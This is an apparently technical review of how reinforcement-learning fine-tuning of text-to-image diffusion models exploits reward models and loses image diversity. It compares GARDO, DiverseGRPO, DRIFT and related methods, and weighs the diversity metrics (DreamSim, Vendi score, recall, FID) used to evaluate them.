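
A score left out of training is not a reliable check for reward hacking if it tends to rise even when the images get worse. In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed that many fine-tuning methods minimize the same kind of loss, and used this to design faster ones. Their method reached a GenEval score of 0.97 on SD3.5-M with about a fifth of the estimated training compute of an earlier method. They take a rise in CLIPScore as a sign that such gains don't come from hacking. This is weak evidence after GenEval training, because Wang and colleagues found in the GDRO study that alignment scores can rise along with the hacking.

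In Ping and colleagues' results, when FLUX.2 klein was trained with GRPO-Guard on GenEval2 alone, CLIP on the GenEval2 prompts rose from 0.281 to 0.312. On the same prompts, PickScore fell from 20.92 to 20.52 and HPSv2 from 0.228 to 0.210. An evaluation using only CLIP would have shown an improvement and missed both declines.

Lee and colleagues also tracked PickScore, which rose at first and declined modestly late in the run. They found this reassuring because the score did not collapse. But a modest decline in PickScore can accompany serious damage, as it did in Flow-GRPO's unpenalized GenEval run. Comparing images from the old and new methods would help, but Lee and colleagues took the earlier method's GenEval reward curve from a published graph instead of rerunning the method. They cautiously conclude that the new designs don't seem to hack more aggressively than the old ones but "do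 not eliminate reward hacking".

*Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (2026) reverses the roles, training on preference scores and using GenEval as the check. SD3.5-M's GenEval accuracy on 200 prompts rose from 63.3% to 69.0% after PickScore training, which the paper presents as further evidence of reduced hacking. The increase does show that the images did not become prettier at the expense of the requested objects. But GenEval also rose in the GRPO-Guard study's PickScore run, despite the repeated faces.

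Researchers who train on several rewards could still keep a real check by leaving each out in turn. With four preference scores, they would train four models on three scores each and test every model on the score it had not seen. This would reveal tricks that fool some of the scorers and not others, though not a bias that all four share. It would also be expensive, considering that the experiments in *Flow-DPPO* took about 140,000 GPU hours. (GARDO makes a different use of several judges, treating their disagreement as a warning during training.)

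An option that takes less work is to reserve one score for checking and to test beforehand, on pairs like those of Hong and colleagues, whether it detects the relevant damage. ArtifactReward could serve this purpose for models that have not trained on it. Hong and colleagues tracked it during their runs with HPSv2, the detector, ORM and the combination, and it did not rise meaningfully in any of them, even while the training rewards went up.

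## GARDO and DiverseGRPO: training on the diversity that is then measured

Reward models grade one image at a time, so adding more of them won't reveal that a generator repeats itself. That takes a score computed from several images at once. In the simplest one, a vision model turns each image in a group into an embedding e, and the group's diversity is the mean cosine distance over all pairs:

diversity = mean over i ≠ j of (1 − eᵢ·eⱼ / (|eᵢ||eⱼ|)).

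Suppose three seeds for "a woman on a horse" give two very similar side views, A and B, and one front view, C. If A and B are 0.05 apart, A and C 0.30, and B and C 0.35, the diversity is the average of these distances, about 0.23. Three identical images would score 0.

This score is the average distance between pairs of images, so it can miss duplicates. Four images that are all 0.35 apart have a diversity of 0.35. If the four images are instead two different pictures, each generated twice, and the two pictures are 0.60 apart, the diversity is higher, at (4 × 0.60)/6 = 0.40.

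GARDO (He et al., December 2025) reports this score, apparently multiplied by 100. It computes the score from four generated images for each of the 200 DrawBench prompts, using embeddings from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model.

| Model | Steps | Task score | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M before training | – | OCR 0.58; GenEval 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
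| **OCR task** | | | | | | | |
| GRPO, no KL | 600 | 0.93 | 4.67 | 0.61 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| GRPO, with KL | 600 | 0.86 | 5.08 | 0.90 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without diversity term | 600 | 0.91 | 5.03 | 0.87 | 22.41 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 5.07 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 5.02 | 0.87 | 22.31 | 9.51 | 21.03 |
| **GenEval task** | | | | | | | |
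| GRPO, no KL | 2,000 | 0.95 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, with KL | 2,000 | 0.81 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 22.5 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without diversity term | 2,000 | 0.95 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 22.1 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Flow-GRPO's image panels left open whether training on rule-based rewards makes pictures repetitive as well as ugly, but the table shows that it does. Without a KL penalty, diversity falls by 17% after OCR training and by 29% after GenEval training. This evidence is independent because neither run rewarded distance between embeddings.

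The runs with a KL penalty kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, but reached only 0.81 on GenEval by the same step. The table doesn't show how much diversity they would have kept at a score of 0.95. These runs also used a weaker penalty (β = 0.01) than Flow-GRPO and did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, so they don't test the original method.

### How GARDO protects variety

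GARDO is designed to keep the benefits of the KL penalty without slowing training, and it has three parts. The first applies the penalty only to images that rank suspiciously higher on the training reward than on other scores. For each image, He and colleagues compute the share of the batch that it beats on the training reward, then subtract the average share that it beats on Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. If OCR accuracy is the training reward, an image that beats 95% of the batch on it but an average of only 25% on the other two scores gets 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. The penalty applies to roughly the 10% of images with the highest values.

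The second part of GARDO replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model at least every 100 steps. An ordinary KL penalty always pulls the trained model towards the original generator, which becomes a hindrance once the trained model is better.

The third part rewards variety by multiplying each positive advantage by the image's distance to its nearest neighbour in the group, again in DINOv3's embedding. If A, B and C from the earlier example each had an advantage of 1 and no closer neighbours, their new advantages would be 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30, so training would reinforce the front view six times as strongly as either side view. Negative advantages are unchanged, so bad images aren't rewarded for being unusual.

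He and colleagues describe this as amplifying the advantages of unusual images, but the printed formula shrinks nearly all positive advantages because the distances are usually well below 1. It favours unusual images only by shrinking their advantages less. It also makes the push away from bad images stronger relative to the pull towards good ones. Removing the diversity term therefore changes this balance as well as the weighting by distance, so the drop from 24.95 to 19.98 on GenEval may not come entirely from the weighting.

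### A score above the base model's

GARDO thus trains on distances in the same embedding that He and colleagues use to measure its diversity, but training uses the nearest neighbour while evaluation uses all pairs, and the prompts are different. All images in a training group also start from the same noise and differ only because of the noise added at each step, whereas in ordinary use a generator's variety comes from the starting noise. The rise on DrawBench therefore shows that the effect carries over to new prompts.

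The trained model scores 24.95 and the base model 21.84, so the trained model's images lie further apart in DINOv3's embedding, but people might not find them more varied. For instance, if the embedding responds strongly to backgrounds and weakly to faces, a generator could raise the score by changing the scenery behind the same woman.

Occasional failures could also raise it. Take four images that are all 0.20 apart, and suppose one of them goes wrong and moves to 0.40 from the other three. The mean rises from 0.20 to

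(3 × 0.20 + 3 × 0.40) / 6 = 0.30,

a gain of half for one spoiled picture.

The other scores make this second explanation unlikely. Adding the diversity term on GenEval raised HPSv3 from 8.61 to 9.27 and CLIPScore from 28.6 to 29.4, and both should have fallen if the extra variety had come from failed images. It is harder to say whether users want this kind of variety. He and colleagues show examples of more varied images, but they report no results from a second embedding or a human vote.

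Their toy problem, where a small network had to find several clusters of high-reward points, is a cleaner test because the clusters can be counted, while pictures of a woman on a horse allow no comparable count. With the diversity term alone, the network found every cluster, including one that the original network visited only a tenth as often as the others.

When training tries to raise a diversity score, a fall in that score is much more convincing than a rise. He and colleagues also combined GARDO with DiffusionNFT, a different reinforcement learning algorithm. After 400 steps on GenEval, the task score was 0.95 and all five held-out scores were above the base model's, with HPSv3 at 12.17 and ImageReward at 1.10. Diversity was 14.57, a third below the base model's, despite the diversity term. This was still higher than in the other DiffusionNFT runs, which scored 11.78 without a KL penalty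 and 13.87 with β = 0.04. The same table gives the base model's diversity, but He and colleagues' discussion compares GARDO's diversity only with that of the other trained models.

This DiffusionNFT result puts a number on what Flow-GRPO's and GRPO-Guard's image panels suggested for PickScore training.

### "Without Reward Hacking"

GARDO's full title describes reinforcement learning "without Reward Hacking". Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, training meets that description only if the true reward does not end below the base model's. If HPSv3 stands in for the true reward, the GenEval run narrowly fails this test, scoring 9.27 against the base model's 9.70. PickScore also ends slightly lower, at 22.34 against 22.40.

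Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, which He and colleagues list among the unseen metrics, both end above the base model's scores. But training uses these two scores to decide which images get the KL penalty. Although it never maximizes them directly, it does restrain images that score poorly on them, so they are less independent than HPSv3 and PickScore. CLIPScore has no role in training and also rises, from 28.2 to 29.4, though the GDRO study gives reason to expect better alignment after GenEval training even when images get worse.

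GARDO removes most of the damage. The GenEval run lost 2.97 points of HPSv3 without a penalty and 0.43 with GARDO. The abstract's statement that GARDO "mitigates reward hacking" fits the table better than the title does.

In the OCR run, HPSv3 is 9.75 at step 600, just above the base model's. By step 1,400, OCR accuracy has risen from 0.92 to 0.96, but HPSv3 has fallen to 9.51 and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03. Aesthetic Score, ImageReward and PickScore have also fallen, and GenEval accuracy has dropped from 0.65 to 0.60. The run would therefore pass the HPSv3 test at step 600 but fail it at step 1,400. Each change is small, and the table has no error margins, but GenEval accuracy is measured with different prompts and a different grader, so a chance dip in one set of images is a less likely explanation.

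The updated reference model may contribute to this decline. After each update, the penalty measures distance from a recent copy of the generator rather than from the original. The reference changes more than a dozen times over 1,400 steps, so many small changes could take the generator far from the original without incurring a large penalty. He and colleagues report only these two points for the OCR run, so the table doesn't show whether the decline would level off.

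### DiverseGRPO's bonus for rare images

GARDO's main experiments use rule-based rewards. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, worked on preference scores, training SD3.5-M and FLUX.1-dev on PickScore and SD3.5-M on HPSv3. (This is not the Flow-GRPO team, whose first author is also named Liu.)

They begin with a model of how variety disappears during training. Divide the images for a prompt into types, such as front views and side views. Let wₖ be the share of type k and r̄ₖ its average reward. If training simply favours whatever scores above average, the shares change according to

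dwₖ/dt = wₖ · (r̄ₖ − average reward of all images).

When the average rewards stay fixed, the solution is

wₖ(t) ∝ wₖ(0) · exp(r̄ₖ·t).

This has the same form as the ideal policy under a KL penalty, with training time t in place of 1/β. In this simplified model, training longer without a penalty has the same effect as weakening the penalty. Even a tiny preference for front views eliminates the side views if the run is long enough.

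DiverseGRPO counters this with a bonus for rare types. It measures the distance between every two images for a prompt with DreamSim, a model designed to match human judgements of visual similarity. A clustering algorithm then sorts the images into groups, and each image in a group of size nₖ, out of N images in all, receives

bonus = √(N/nₖ).

With 20 front views and 4 side views, the bonus is √(24/20) ≈ 1.10 for a front view and √(24/4) ≈ 2.45 for a side view. Training adds 0.7 times the bonus to the quality score. In the simplified model, if front views score 0.1 higher on quality, they would settle at about 55% of the images instead of replacing the side views, because the bonus for side views grows as they become rarer. One run produced a rare side view of an elephant at step 720. That image received a larger bonus, and the generator kept making side views later in training.

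Unlike GARDO's multiplier, this bonus also goes to bad images, so an image that is unusual because it is broken still receives it. The quality scores suggest this was not a serious problem, since CLIPScore, ImageReward, PickScore and UnifiedReward all ended slightly higher than in the runs without the bonus.

DiverseGRPO also changes the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues found that the first third of the generation steps accounts for about 66% of the differences between images, because composition takes shape early. The usual penalty divides by the variance of the added noise, which is largest in those steps, so the penalty is weakest when most of the differences arise. DiverseGRPO drops the division and applies the penalty only in the first four steps.

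### DreamSim as reward and metric

| Generator and training reward | DreamSim, Flow-GRPO | DreamSim, DiverseGRPO | FID, Flow-GRPO | FID, DiverseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 0.1278 | 0.1517 | 56.2 | 43.1 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.1382 | 0.1575 | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| SD3.5-M, HPSv3 | 0.1625 | 0.1851 | 34.0 | 29.8 |

(Higher DreamSim distances mean more varied images. Lower FID means that the images are closer to the base model's.)

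The headline result is a 13% to 18% gain in semantic diversity at matched quality, measured by DreamSim distance. DreamSim also defines the groups that earn the bonus, so this result has the same weakness as GARDO's DINOv3 score. One of Liu and colleagues' ablations, which used the early-step penalty alone, is better evidence. The penalty doesn't use DreamSim, so DreamSim is a held-out metric for it, and DreamSim distance still rose compared with Flow-GRPO. Adding the bonus raised it further.

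The results table has no row for the base model, so it doesn't show how much of the lost variety DiverseGRPO preserved. On SD3.5-M with PickScore, DiverseGRPO's distance is 0.024 higher than Flow-GRPO's. This gain would be about three-quarters of the loss if the base model scored 0.16, but only a fifth if it scored 0.25.

The table compares DiverseGRPO with Flow-GRPO trained without the standard defence, a KL penalty, because Liu and colleagues found that the penalty slowed training too much for a comparison at equal quality. Including the penalty would have been worth the extra computing time on SD3.5-M, where the original Flow-GRPO run with a penalty reached almost the same PickScore as the one without.

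FID, short for Fréchet Inception Distance, gives a view from a different embedding. It summarizes two sets of images by the means and covariances of their embeddings, which come from the Inception network, and measures how far apart the summaries are. If each embedding were a single number, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the formula would be

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

The FID rises when a generator collapses, which shrinks σ, but also with any change in style, which moves μ. Liu and colleagues compare trained images with the base model's, and the early-step penalty pulls the generator towards that base model. The lower FIDs are consistent with the claim that DiverseGRPO keeps more variety, but they could also result from a smaller change in style.

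In a human evaluation described on the project page, Liu and colleagues asked people about style diversity and content diversity as well as visual quality and agreement with the prompt. They report that DiverseGRPO was clearly better in both quality and diversity. The earlier human evaluations of GRPO-Guard and GDRO did not ask about diversity. The short description omits the procedure, including whether people saw several images per prompt. If DiverseGRPO was again compared with Flow-GRPO without a penalty, a win would be expected.

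### Training on FID itself

A score for a whole set of images can also serve as the reward. In *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained SiT-XL/2, a flow-based generator that takes an ImageNet class label, such as "lion" or "balloon", instead of a prompt. They generated a reference set of 5,000 images, replaced 50 of them with new images of the same classes, and computed the FID between the updated set and real photographs. All 50 new images received the same reward, which rises as the FID falls. The current model generated a new reference set every ten steps.

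FID fell from 8.30 to 5.77 in 450 steps. To test whether the generator had just learned to exploit the Inception network used to compute FID, Li and colleagues computed the same kind of distance with DINOv2 embeddings. That distance fell by almost the same percentage, from 230.39 to 164.88, so the improvement isn't specific to one embedding. GARDO's and DiverseGRPO's main diversity scores have no such check.

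But FID mixes quality with variety, and using a different embedding doesn't separate them. In the one-number version, suppose the real photographs have σ = 1. A generator with the right spread but a mean that is off by 2 has an FID of 4. If training halves the error in the mean but shrinks the spread to 0.8, FID falls to 1² + 0.2² = 1.04, so it improves by about three-quarters even though the spread is a fifth smaller.

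Li and colleagues' other measurements may show a mild version of this. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, rose from 0.698 to 0.729. Recall, the share of real photographs that fall within the range of the generated images, dropped from 0.753 to 0.726. Coverage, the share of real photographs with a generated image close by, rose from 0.870 to 0.895. Li and colleagues conclude that diversity is well preserved, which is reasonable because recall fell only slightly and coverage rose slightly. The 30% improvement in FID probably comes more from better images than from greater variety.

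FID also stopped improving as training continued. With 250 generation steps, it was best at training step 450 and rose to 6.04 by step 500. With 50 generation steps, the number used in training, it was best (7.57) at training step 100 and rose to 8.24 by step 500. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the generator adapting to the shorter generation process. Studies of SD3.5-M usually train with 10 generation steps and test with 40, so the point in training at which a run seems to peak may depend on the number of generation steps used for testing.

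FID worked well as a held-out check in the same study. Li and colleagues trained SiT on ImageReward until the reward levelled off, and FID rose to 34.26 as the images became repetitive and developed strange rainbow patterns.

Using FID this way is harder for text-to-image generators. ImageNet has many photographs of lions, but nobody has a representative set of photographs for every prompt a user might type, and Li and colleagues leave building such sets to future work. The base model's images can serve as the reference set, as they did for DiverseGRPO, but then FID also worsens with every improvement that makes the images look different from the base model's.

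## DRIFT: four diversity metrics applied to the same models

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with and without a KL penalty, its own reruns of GARDO and DiverseGRPO, and a new method, DRIFT, measuring every model in the same way. It includes the base model, which is missing from DiverseGRPO's results table, and reports four diversity metrics, while GARDO's table has only one. (Flow-GRPO and DiverseGRPO also have first authors named Liu, but the three teams are different.) The first version, from January 2026, covered only Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older diffusion model. A revision added SD3.5-M, trained on either PickScore or HPSv2.

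### How the scores work

The main comparison uses 40 prompts and 40 images per prompt, or 1,600 images for each model. Every model starts from the same seeds.

DreamSim diversity is the average squared distance between the DreamSim embeddings of two images for the same prompt. Each prompt has 40 images, which make 780 pairs, and the final score is the mean over the 40 prompts. CLIP diversity is the same calculation with CLIP's image embeddings. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is twice the cosine distance, so scores from studies that use squared distance are not on the same scale as scores from studies that use cosine distance.

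Generalized recall measures how much of a reference set the trained model's images cover. Each image from the trained model gets a sphere in embedding space, just large enough to reach its tenth-nearest neighbour among that model's own images. Recall is the share of reference images that fall inside at least one sphere. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) introduced this method with real images as the reference set, whereas Liu and colleagues use the base model's images.

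The Vendi score starts from a table K of similarities between all n images, in which every image has similarity 1 with itself. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of K/n, which add up to 1, the score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

*The Vendi Score* (2022) adapts a measure from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of species. A set of n identical images scores 1, and a set of n images with nothing in common scores n.

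FID also uses the base model's images as its reference, as in DiverseGRPO's table. With μ and Σ for the mean and covariance of 2,048 Inception features, the full formula is

‖μ_ref − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_ref + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_ref Σ_gen)^½).

### Two sets with the same average distance

An average distance and a Vendi score can differ for the same set of images. Suppose eight images consist of two pictures, each generated four times, and the two pictures have orthogonal embeddings, so their cosine distance is 1. Of the 28 pairs of images, 16 combine different pictures and 12 combine copies of the same picture, so the mean distance is 16/28 ≈ 0.57. K/8 has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and six of 0, so the Vendi score is exp(ln 2) = 2, the number of different pictures.

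Now take eight images that are all 0.57 apart. The mean distance is the same, but K/8 has one eigenvalue of 0.5 and seven of 1/14. The Vendi score is

exp(0.5·ln 2 + 0.5·ln 14) ≈ 5.3.

A user who wants eight suggestions for a book cover would much prefer the second set, but its mean distance is no higher than the first set's.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness on a larger scale. It compared 21 diversity measures on text and simulated vectors, changing one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the categories were. Several measures did better than mean pairwise distance on all three, and graph entropy did best overall. The sets had 10,000 items and no images, so the ranking may not hold for a set of 40 dog images.

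Forty images can't have a Vendi score above 40, but DRIFT reports 72.7 for SD3.5-M. Liu and colleagues must therefore have computed the score over images for many prompts together, which mixes diversity within prompts with diversity across them.

Two generators could each make two images for "a fisherman" and two for "a judge". The first makes a close portrait and a distant figure for each prompt, but the fisherman's pair is identical to the judge's. The second makes the portrait twice for the fisherman and the distant figure twice for the judge. If the two pictures are orthogonal, both generators have a pooled Vendi score of 2, but the average distance within a prompt is 1 for the first generator and 0 for the second.

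### The measured effect of the KL penalty

On the 40 prompts, training SD3.5-M on PickScore with plain GRPO, which has no penalty, lowers its DreamSim diversity from 0.647 to 0.376 and its Vendi score from 72.7 to 36.2. With the penalty, they fall to 0.401 and 39.1. The penalty therefore prevents about 9% of the loss in DreamSim diversity and 8% of the loss in Vendi score.

Liu and colleagues repeated the evaluation on 200 prompts, with similar results.

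| Model | DreamSim | CLIP | Recall | Vendi | FID | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M before training | 0.649 | 0.214 | 1.000 | 81.2 | 0.0 | 0.29 |
| CADS (no training) | 0.691 | 0.231 | 0.598 | 84.8 | 5.8 | 0.27 |
| **Trained on PickScore** | | | | | | |
| GRPO, no KL | 0.361 | 0.102 | 0.081 | 36.8 | 47.3 | 0.80 |
| GRPO, with KL | 0.394 | 0.112 | 0.117 | 40.2 | 42.4 | 0.81 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.447 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 49.7 | 31.5 | 0.79 |
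| GARDO | 0.449 | 0.115 | 0.105 | 46.8 | 37.6 | 0.84 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.433 | 0.115 | 0.092 | 45.7 | 36.5 | 0.87 |
| DRIFT | 0.459 | 0.134 | 0.181 | 50.2 | 36.3 | 0.94 |
| **Trained on HPSv2** | | | | | | |
| GRPO, no KL | 0.348 | 0.120 | 0.023 | 31.7 | 54.7 | 0.74 |
| GRPO, with KL | 0.373 | 0.131 | 0.038 | 40.2 | 47.9 | 0.75 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.336 | 0.115 | 0.013 | 27.6 | 60.3 | 0.86 |
| GARDO | 0.404 | 0.146 | 0.051 | 33.3 | 43.5 | 0.87 |
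| DiverseGRPO | 0.406 | 0.146 | 0.055 | 33.7 | 42.3 | 0.86 |
| DRIFT | 0.440 | 0.169 | 0.064 | 40.1 | 44.5 | 0.92 |

(The last column is the training reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The first two rows give it for PickScore. Nabla-GFlowNet is a method that uses the reward model's gradients.)

These results differ from those in Flow-GRPO, whose PickScore model made varied pictures with the penalty and collapsed without it, probably because Liu and colleagues used a weaker penalty. They set β to 0.001, a tenth of the value Flow-GRPO used for PickScore. In the formula for the ideal policy, dividing β by ten raises every probability ratio to the tenth power. If one of two equally common images would have become 1.3 times as likely as the other, it instead becomes 1.3¹⁰ ≈ 14 times as likely. Real runs don't reach that ideal, but the calculation gives an idea of how much weaker the penalty is. The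 penalized run also ended with slightly more reward than the unpenalized one, so the penalty can't have held it back much.

The length of the runs may matter too. DRIFT's list of training settings gives the number of updates per epoch but not the total, and its rescaled rewards can't be compared with Flow-GRPO's PickScores. If the DRIFT runs went further, they would have lost more variety at any given β. The two studies also trained on different prompts.

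So the DRIFT numbers don't refute Flow-GRPO's panels, but they do show that the label "with KL" means little without the value of β. GARDO's experiments with DiffusionNFT had already suggested this, since diversity fell by more than a third even at β = 0.04.

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that a KL penalty is the wrong kind of remedy. Training computes the penalty only on images that the current model generates, so once side views disappear from those images, nothing in the update brings them back. This plausibly explains why a penalty fails to restore lost variety, though a stronger penalty could still prevent the loss. Testing that would take several values of β, and the paper lists only one.

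On PickScore, plain GRPO's DreamSim diversity is 0.287 lower than the base model's. DiverseGRPO avoids 25% of that loss, GARDO 30% and DRIFT 34%. All three also reach a higher reward than plain GRPO, but even DRIFT's model keeps only 71% of the base model's diversity.

The paper's standard deviations are tiny, at most 0.0042 for any DreamSim score on SD3.5-M. They probably reflect repeated image generation rather than repeated training, because the paper also reports one for the base model, which was not retrained. Scores could vary more between two training runs with the same settings.

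### Where the metrics disagree

All four diversity metrics fall sharply in every preference-training run, but they are much less consistent in showing which models lost more diversity.

On the 40 prompts, for models trained on HPSv2, GARDO scores higher than plain GRPO on DreamSim diversity (0.410 vs. 0.387) but lower on Vendi score (31.7 vs. 33.8). GARDO's images for each prompt may have been further apart while its images for different prompts were more alike, or its images may have formed fewer, more distant clusters. But GARDO leads on both metrics on the 200 prompts, so the disagreement is weak evidence for either explanation, and rankings based on only 40 prompts are also tentative.

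A more robust disagreement between the metrics is over whether training on PickScore or HPSv2 reduces diversity more. All six training methods lose more under HPSv2 when measured by DreamSim diversity and recall, but five of the six lose more under PickScore when measured by CLIP diversity. For GARDO, DreamSim diversity is 0.449 after PickScore training and 0.404 after HPSv2 training, while CLIP diversity is 0.115 after PickScore training and 0.146 after HPSv2 training. DreamSim diversity and CLIP diversity use the same formula on the same images, so the difference must come from the embeddings.

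The Vendi scores here mostly agree with the DreamSim scores. GRPO with a KL penalty has a Vendi score of exactly 40.23 under both rewards, although all its other scores differ between the two, so the match could be a coincidence or a copying error. If the HPSv2 figure is right, this method ranks first of six by Vendi score, narrowly ahead of DRIFT, but fourth by DreamSim diversity.

### What recall measures when the base model is the reference

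CADS, a sampling method that needs no training, adds noise to the prompt's embedding early in generation and gradually removes it. CADS raises SD3.5-M's DreamSim diversity, CLIP diversity and Vendi score above the ordinary model's, but recall falls to 0.70 on the 40 prompts and to about 0.60 on the 200.

Recall here measures overlap with the base model, so a generator that made everything the base model makes and some new things would keep a high recall. The drop suggests that CADS replaces some of the base model's images with others. A generator can therefore lose recall while becoming more varied.

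This matters even more after training, because a model could learn to render every scene in warmer light while keeping as many compositions as before. All its images could then fall outside the region where the base model's images lie, which would put its recall near 0. Plain GRPO's recall of 0.023 after HPSv2 training therefore reflects some mixture of lost variety and changed style, in proportions that recall alone doesn't show.

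The base model's perfect recall and its FID of 0 are also less informative than they look, because they come from comparing its images with themselves. A second set of images from the base model, made with new seeds, would show how far recall falls and FID rises by chance alone. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) found that this type of recall can fail to detect that two distributions are identical, so part of the drop for CADS may not be caused by CADS. The same paper criticizes this type of recall for its sensitivity to outliers. A generated image far from all the others gets a very large sphere, which may cover many reference images that the generator never comes close to producing.

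Low recall also distorts percentage gains. Liu and colleagues report that DRIFT improves diversity by 35% on average over the other training methods. This is an equally weighted average of 16 figures, one for each combination of four metrics, two generators and two rewards. Recall on SD3.5-M after HPSv2 training rises by 137%, which contributes 8.5 of the 35 percentage points. Most of that 137% comes from the comparison with Nabla-GFlowNet, whose recall is so close to zero (0.013) that DRIFT's 0.064 is about five times as high. With either method, more than 90% of the base model's images lie outside the region that the trained model covers.

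### DRIFT trains on DreamSim

DRIFT makes three changes to GRPO. It generates twice as many images as it needs for each prompt and trains on the half that lie closest together in DreamSim's embedding, which leaves out images with unusual rewards. It adds noise to the prompt embeddings during training, as CADS does during sampling. It also gives each image a bonus equal to its average squared DreamSim distance from the rest of its group, capped at 1 to limit how much a broken image is rewarded for being unlike the others.

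Liu and colleagues' proof that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged relies on a condition that DRIFT doesn't meet. The proof uses a known result about rewarding the change in some quantity at each step, which requires that quantity to be zero, or at least constant, at the end. In DRIFT, the paper derives that these changes add up to the diversity of the finished image, which varies between images. If one image has a reward of 0.90 and a diversity of 0.1, and another has 0.85 and 0.4, a bonus with weight 0.6 gives totals of 0.96 and 1.09 (ignoring discounting), which reverses their order. DRIFT therefore trades some reward for DreamSim distance, as a diversity bonus should.

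DreamSim diversity is therefore a training target for DRIFT, and CLIP diversity is closely related to it. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) joins the embeddings of CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO and fine-tunes the result on human judgements. Recall and Vendi score might be more independent of the training target, but the DRIFT paper's description of them doesn't name the network that produces their embeddings.

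DRIFT's results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 after PickScore training look like those of a model that has exploited a diversity metric. Its DreamSim diversity is 33% higher than that of GRPO with a KL penalty and its CLIP diversity is 40% higher, but its Vendi score is only 3% higher and its recall less than 1% higher. After HPSv2 training, its lead on the last two metrics is larger, at 18% for Vendi score and 21% for recall. On SD3.5-M with PickScore, DRIFT leads the KL-penalized model by 17% on DreamSim diversity and by more on each of the other three metrics, so metric exploitation is a poor explanation there.

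An ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 tests the prompt noise and the bonus separately. The noise alone raised DreamSim diversity by 9%, and the bonus alone raised it by 50%. DreamSim is a held-out metric for the noise, which doesn't use it, whereas the bonus maximizes it. The bonus also raised Vendi score by 22% and recall by 49%, so its effect isn't confined to DreamSim.

Compared with the average of the other training methods, DRIFT's FID is better by 5% (PickScore) and 9% (HPSv2) on SD3.5-M, but worse by 4% and 2% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The differences from individual methods can be much larger. On SD3.5-M with PickScore, DRIFT is 23% better than plain GRPO and 15% worse than Nabla-GFlowNet. Liu and colleagues conclude that more diversity and reward do not always bring a model closer to the base model's distribution. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, GRPO with a KL penalty has the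 best FID, at 18.1 against DRIFT's 22.1. This is unsurprising, since the penalty is the method's only addition to GRPO and pulls the model towards the base model.

DRIFT's tables measure quality only with the reward that training maximized, not with a held-out score. The printed samples are therefore the only evidence that its extra variety doesn't come from spoiled images. GARDO could address the same doubt because it also reported HPSv3.

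### What DreamSim may not register

Fu and colleagues trained DreamSim on the choices of people who saw a reference image and two variants and picked the variant more like the reference. It matches their choices 96% of the time. This figure describes clear cases, because they kept only the image triplets with unanimous votes, about 20,000 of 100,000.

They also altered the images and checked how often DreamSim's choices stayed the same. Mirroring the reference image changed the choices least, and replacing the background with noise changed them less than replacing the foreground. Compared with OpenCLIP and DINO, DreamSim depended more on colour and less on areas such as sky and road. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) likewise found that damage to the foreground changed DreamSim's score more than damage to the background, and that slight cropping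 hardly affected it.

These sensitivities resemble human ones, which is mostly an advantage, but DreamSim is least sensitive to some kinds of homogenization. If, after training, every horse faced left or every dog stood in the same meadow, DreamSim diversity might fall only a little, even though a user who wanted different settings would notice the repeated meadow at once.

Faces are a more serious uncertainty, since identical faces were the main sign of collapse in the GRPO-Guard study. Fu and colleagues made DreamSim's training images from lists of objects, foods, flowers and scenes. They found that DreamSim responds strongly to whether people are present, which doesn't establish that it responds to who they are. *DiffSim* (2024) similarly criticizes CLIP and DINO embeddings for emphasizing an object's category over its finer appearance. Two women with different faces belong to the same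 category, so a generator might replace many faces with one without changing these distances much. A simple, direct test would be to generate portraits of one person and of many people with the same pose and lighting, then compare the scores.

### Comparison with human judgement

Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, compared Vendi scores with human judgements of diversity. They showed raters two sets of eight images of the same thing, such as apples, and asked which set was more diverse in a named attribute, such as colour. They collected 24,591 judgements on five generators. With the most suitable embedding, the Vendi score matched the raters' judgement about 65% of the time, and 80% when the two generators differed more.

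By that standard, a fall in Vendi score from 72.7 to 36.2 is very likely a loss people would see. On PickScore, the KL penalty raised the score only from 36.2 to 39.1, a difference people might not see. The accuracy figures don't transfer exactly, because DRIFT pools images for many prompts and doesn't specify an attribute.

People also needed to be told which attribute to judge. In a pilot study with known answers, experts asked only which set was more diverse were right 30% of the time with sets of four images and 27% with sets of eight, no better than chance. When they were told the attribute, accuracy rose to 83% with four images and 53% with eight. Asking them to count the different colours or materials in each set first raised accuracy with eight images to 78%. Without that guidance, they may have counted irrelevant differences.

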